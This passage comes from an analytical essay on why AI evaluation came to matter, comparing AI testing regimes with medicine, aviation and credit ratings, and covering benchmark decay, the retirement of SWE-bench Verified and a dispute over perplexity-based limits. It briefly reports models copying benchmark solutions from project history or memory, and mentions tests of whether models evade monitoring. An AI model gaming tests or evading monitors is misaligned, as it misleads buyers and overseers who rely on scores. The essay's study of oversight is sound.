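A stricter rule for open weights would bind only developers within the regulator's reach. Carpenter and Ezell think international agreement matters much more for AI than for medicines, because a dangerous model can spread across borders and developers can move to countries with weaker rules. American regulators can stop a foreign company from selling an unapproved drug in American pharmacies, but they could not have stopped Z.ai from publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 in China.

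## Why evaluation took on these roles

Engineers tested AI models for decades before buyers, regulators and governments began to rely on the results. This table compares the six AI cases with the older testing regimes.

| Case | Who tests | Who relies on the result | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena's leaderboard | Members of the public, voting on a private company's website | Buyers, developers and investors | Buyers, by picking another model |
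| EU AI Act | Mostly the developer; notified bodies or outside evaluators for some products | The Commission and national authorities | The same authorities, by orders and fines; notified bodies, by refusing a certificate |
| US testing before release | Federal agencies, partly with a secret benchmark | The White House and the security agencies | Officials, by request or through export controls |
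| China's filing rules | The company, then officials | The Cyberspace Administration | The same agency, by withholding acceptance |
| US tests of Chinese models | CAISI, sometimes with UK AISI | Congress, agencies and companies choosing a model | Congress and agencies, by excluding models from government systems |
| Outside auditors | Groups such as METR and Apollo, usually by invitation | The developer, its board and the public | Mostly the developer |
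| Credit ratings | Agencies that borrowers pay | Investors, banks and financial regulators | Investors, and regulators through capital rules |
| Car safety stars | Public programmes and an insurers' institute | Car buyers | Buyers, and carmakers by changing the design |
| Medicines (US) | The drug company | The FDA, doctors and patients | The FDA |
| Aircraft (US) | The manufacturer, some of whose staff act for the FAA | The FAA and airlines | The FAA |
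| Riskier medical devices (EU) | The manufacturer and a notified body | Hospitals and patients | The notified body and national authorities |

An outside authority decides whether a medicine or an aircraft goes on sale, while an AI developer mostly decides for itself what to do about an auditor's findings. There are five common explanations for why AI evaluation came to matter to so many people, and each accounts for some of these cases but fails on at least one.

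### Buyers and regulators know less than developers

An employment agency cannot see how the applicants that Tern rejected would have done in the job, and a patient cannot see whether a pill is damaging the liver, so both need someone else to test the product. This explanation fits medicines best, because Congress gave the FDA its powers after people had died from a product whose danger they could not detect. It fits credit ratings badly. By Partnoy's account, the rating agencies prospered even as their ratings became worse warnings of trouble, because the law made a good rating valuable whether or not it gave investors new information.

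The explanation also assumes that measuring something does not change it. In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder found that rankings changed American law schools. *U.S. News* ranked the schools partly by their students' entrance test scores, and some schools moved applicants with weaker scores to part-time courses, where their scores did not count at the time. The magazine also asked academics and lawyers to rate each school's reputation. Those who knew little about a school could rely on its rank from the previous year, so a high rank helped a school rank high again.

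Arena shows the best models more often, which gives their developers more votes and questions to learn from. Developers can also enter many versions of a model and release the one that scores highest.

### Tests wear out

Buyers' ignorance creates a demand for tests, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will supply good ones. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, explain why with a small model. A benchmark score $s$ has three parts:

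$$s = q + \xi + \frac{\varepsilon}{B}$$

Here $q$ is the model's true quality, $\xi$ is bias, such as the boost from leaked questions, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. $B$ is the benchmark's validity, which in this formula mostly means how well its questions distinguish the best models from each other. Suppose noise typically moves a score by two points when $B$ is 1. If $B$ falls to 0.5, noise typically moves it by four points, and a three-point lead that was meaningful before could easily be luck.

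A test becomes less valid as models improve, because a question that every leading model answers correctly can't distinguish between them. Validity also falls when questions leak. The newsletter Understanding AI traces this decline in MMLU, a test of general knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% three years later. Scores rose less than four points over the next two years, and companies then stopped reporting them. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%.

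The formula simplifies what happens near such a ceiling, where scores bunch together instead of scattering more widely. Either way, nobody can tell from the scores which model is better.

Replacing a worn-out test costs money, and whoever pays for the new one shares the benefit with buyers, regulators and rivals. Suppose that spending $I$ on a benchmark creates a value to society of $100\sqrt{I}$. One more unit of spending then adds $50/\sqrt{I}$, and it is worth paying until that equals the one unit it costs:

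$$\frac{50}{\sqrt{I}} = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad I = 2{,}500$$

As an invented example, suppose that spending $I$ on a benchmark creates $100\sqrt{I}$ of value for society. A producer who captures only a fifth of that value gains $10/\sqrt{I}$ from each extra unit of spending, and so stops at $I = 100$, which yields a benchmark worth 1,000. The best amount for society is 2,500, which would yield a benchmark worth 5,000. A producer who captured half of the value would still spend only a quarter of the best amount. Nobody has measured what share real producers capture.

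Esposito and Zhang add that replacement gets more expensive as models improve, because few people can write questions that are hard enough. Their evidence is pay data on more than 1,000 lawyers, doctors, engineers and finance professionals who do AI work through a company called micro1. Those doing the hardest quarter of tasks earned a premium about 28 percentage points higher than those doing the easiest, after allowing for field, credentials and experience. But micro1 supplies such experts, so it gains if AI companies believe they are scarce. The data also reflect what developers will pay for difficult work in general, including producing training data, rather than what a public benchmark is worth.

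Philanthropists have funded some of the missing evaluation work. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, invited research proposals after concluding that evaluations were not on track to fill the role that governments and companies expected of them.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, was a standard test for eighteen months. OpenAI published it in August 2024 and announced in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) that it would stop using it. At least 59.4% of the tasks OpenAI audited had tests that rejected correct solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* adds that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. In the formula's terms, the leaked answers added bias and the faulty tests reduced validity.

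OpenAI recommended another test, SWE-Bench Pro, which lost its usefulness faster. The top pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. AI agents and a human researcher judged 200 tasks faulty, while five experienced software developers counted 249. One task's instructions specified a single space but its hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

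The 80.3% score is itself a warning sign. The best model passed about 587 tasks, but only 531 were sound even by the lower count of faults. It must therefore have passed at least 56 faulty ones, perhaps because the tests were too lenient or because it had seen the answers.

Changing the test also changed the ranking of products. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding tools in June, after finding that some models copied the solution from a project's history. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, then rose from 65 to 76 points on that index and passed Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, at 73. On SWE-Bench Pro alone, Codex had scored 31. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to want the test dropped. The faults were real, but the detailed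 audit came from a competitor with something to gain, which supports Esposito and Zhang's argument about money.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that companies use leaderboard scores to decide which coding tools to buy. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish an audit trail with the results of checks for leaks, the hidden requirements behind the tests and a second score on any cleaner subset. Esposito and Zhang make a compatible proposal to keep live questions secret but publish how testers choose, check and retire them.

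Tests that have become too easy for models do more damage in safety decisions than in sales. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* notes that developers justify a release partly by showing that a model's risk stays below some limit. A dangerous-capability test can support that claim while models fail it. Once they pass, the test no longer puts an upper limit on what they can do.

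### Lawmakers leave the details to testers

Legislators can't set acceptable error rates for software that nobody has built yet. The EU AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy and leaves standards bodies, notified bodies and developers to work out what that means. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) describes this as an arrangement among three parties. A regulator that lacks some expertise, access or credibility relies on an intermediary that has it, and the intermediary deals with the regulated company. But the intermediary has its own aims, and the company may win it over. For example, TÜV Rheinland always made an appointment before it visited the maker of the faulty breast implants, and the evaluator in the Tern example earns more by softening its report.

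The Act relies on outside assessors less often than its reputation suggests. For most sensitive uses, lawmakers have delegated the assessment to the developer.

China does not fit this explanation. Its officials wrote the details themselves, including a list of 31 risks and a 5% limit on needless refusals, but still required a test. They also kept the final decision, which suggests that they wanted control over each launch as well as expertise. The EU also wrote a number into law where it could find one, using a computing-power threshold to identify systemic-risk models.

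### Governments without legal powers use tests to persuade

CAISI cannot order an American developer to change a model, but it can tell the developer about flaws it finds before launch, and it says this has led to voluntary improvements. Schwab and colleagues found that almost no national testing institutes can act on their own findings. Publishing a bad result might put more pressure on a developer, but CAISI's agreements with American developers don't provide for publication, so it can persuade only the company itself.

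The withdrawal of Fable 5 is the counterexample, because the administration used export controls and needed neither persuasion nor a test score. Persuasion also isn't always a substitute for missing powers. The AI Office in Brussels can fine developers and order their models off the market, but it still prefers to talk to them first.

### Companies prefer testing to liability or licences

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the British accounting scholar Michael Power tried to explain why audits had spread through British public life since the 1980s. He argued that auditors had come to check an organisation's systems of control more than the work itself, a practice he called the "control of control". This suits the organisation, because it designs the systems. Under the White House accord, outsiders similarly assess each company's own monitoring, and the company has no legal obligation to anyone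 if the assessment goes badly.

Power also thought that audits often produce comfort instead of information. METR's review of Anthropic in November 2026 is a partial exception. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story on Boston 25 News, METR spent about 11 weeks with internal data and interviewed staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and said that the company's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", an awkward finding shortly before a record share sale. But Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates, and a co-founder conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

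Amodei's proposals count against the idea that companies want testing in order to avoid licensing. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) summarises an essay of 30 November in which Anthropic's chief executive again asked for a regulator that could ban a release, and argued that voluntary measures would not bind everyone. Hashim's criticism of the company's leaked draft bill is a reason for doubt, and a large company can afford a licence more easily than a small rival can. Companies do not always like testing, either. European carmakers attacked Euro NCAP in 1997, although its star ratings had no legal force.

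### Rivalry makes measurement valuable

Lancieri (2025) argues in *AI regulation* that governments use their rules to promote national interests in AI, while companies try to shape those rules and sometimes capture them. Evaluations can serve the same purposes. The American evaluations of Chinese models are the clearest case, because the Commerce Secretary presented the first of them as a contest with an adversary.

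The size of the American lead could also affect how much American companies are willing to slow down. In a passage Qian quotes, Amodei writes that if democracies slow their progress by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will overtake them. By that reasoning, CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lead would mean that America could pause for at most eight months. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

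Rivalry does little to explain China's filing rules. The Cyberspace Administration publishes the names of the services it accepts but not their scores, so neither a company nor a government could use the process to show that its models were ahead.

### The dispute over perplexity

Rival companies that want to limit themselves together need a measure, because none of them will hold back without a way to see whether the others are doing so. OpenAI says in *People must remain in control of the future* that it paused work on its most capable models in September 2026, at a real competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards.

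Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a yardstick on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in text that it did not train on. If the model gave the token that actually came next a probability of $p_i$ at each of $n$ positions, its log-perplexity is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

and a lower number is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which means that it typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms. The model that began producing major results in mathematics scored about 0.76, or 47%. Pachocki expects further new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, and wants developers to agree not to pass some limit until they can monitor their models better.

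Such a limit could soon matter. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, that OpenAI's figure fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken nearly three years at the old rate and would take less than five months at the new one.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but objected that perplexity covers only pretraining, when a model learns from a huge body of text. Developers then improve the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers and can make it much more capable without changing its perplexity. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese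 news report, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with a capability index that Anthropic uses internally.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A perplexity-based limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity misses gains made after pretraining, and proposed using it alongside other measurements.

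Which company has to stop first depends on the measure used. A limit on perplexity most constrains a company whose strength is pretraining, while a limit on the finished model's ability most constrains the company with the best product. The condition for passing the limit matters too, since a company that already had a better way to monitor its models could carry on while its rivals waited. OpenAI and Anthropic each recommended something they were already doing or had promised to do. OpenAI reported scores on its own private codebase, which other companies can't use. Kaplan preferred tests of finished models, checks on whether they can evade monitoring, and outside evaluators inside the company, which Anthropic had promised in September.

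This does not prove that either company was seeking an advantage. OpenAI's recent progress has come largely from pretraining, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, so a strict limit would restrict the method that was working best for it. Anthropic has also argued against its own interest in a related debate. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, so the threshold in the Hawley and Blumenthal bill would not have covered them. Since June the company has recommended a threshold of $10^{25}$ for large developers, although it expects that figure to cover more of its own models than most rivals'.

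Other companies were less interested. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports Microsoft's objection that scores from different developers aren't directly comparable. The proposal set no first limit or date. More importantly, it does not specify the safety milestone or who would verify it, according to Reuters as cited in IBTimes' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

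### Did the tests decide anything?

In almost every AI case, a sceptic can find the real cause somewhere other than the evaluation. The US government took Fable 5 off the market without citing a test score, using a power Congress had granted for controlling exports. Washington gave the same advice after finding DeepSeek weak in 2025 and GLM-5.3 strong in 2026. Chinese officials can pass or fail a chatbot on questions they choose. The EU has sent letters but has not restricted any model because of an evaluation, and there is little direct evidence that Arena's rankings change what people buy. Outside AI, Britain tested Huawei's equipment for a decade and then banned it after American sanctions. Qian writes of the contest with China that numbers "don't drive decisions", and that could be true of most cases in the table.

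Even the rules that companies set for themselves leave room for judgment. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) explains that developers name dangerous capabilities in advance and connect test results to decisions about development and release. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thinks that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data and then decides by intuition. For example, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, days after METR had estimated that AI was making research at the company about 1.9 times as fast. METR's figure referred to a somewhat stronger internal model, so the two statements do not directly contradict each other. But a company that chooses the threshold, runs the tests and interprets the results can nearly always defend the decision it prefers. thezvi grants that most of these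 decisions have been good.

On this view, evaluation spread because it makes decisions already made for other reasons look like expert judgement. Power's subtitle, *Rituals of Verification*, fits this idea.

One way to check the sceptic's claim is to ask whether the opposite result would have changed the outcome. It probably would not have prevented the ban on Huawei. But better evidence would have let thalidomide onto the American market, since Kelsey kept it off because the company's evidence was inadequate. Volkswagen would have gone on selling its diesels if the road tests had found clean exhaust. In AI, the best candidate for a result that changed the outcome is Apollo's evaluation of an early Claude Opus 4, because Anthropic trained the model further before releasing it. The sceptic can fairly answer that Anthropic was free to ignore Apollo's advice.

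The credit rating downgrades of 2007 and 2008 are the hardest case for the sceptical view. Banks did not want them, and regulators did not want to force sales into a falling market. The downgrades still raised the capital banks had to hold, because officials had written that consequence into the rules years before anyone knew what the ratings would be. AI has few rules like that. A score on the American benchmark decides whether a model is covered by the framework, but developers can formally decline to take part. China's 2024 document set pass marks, but let a company that missed one explain how it planned to improve.
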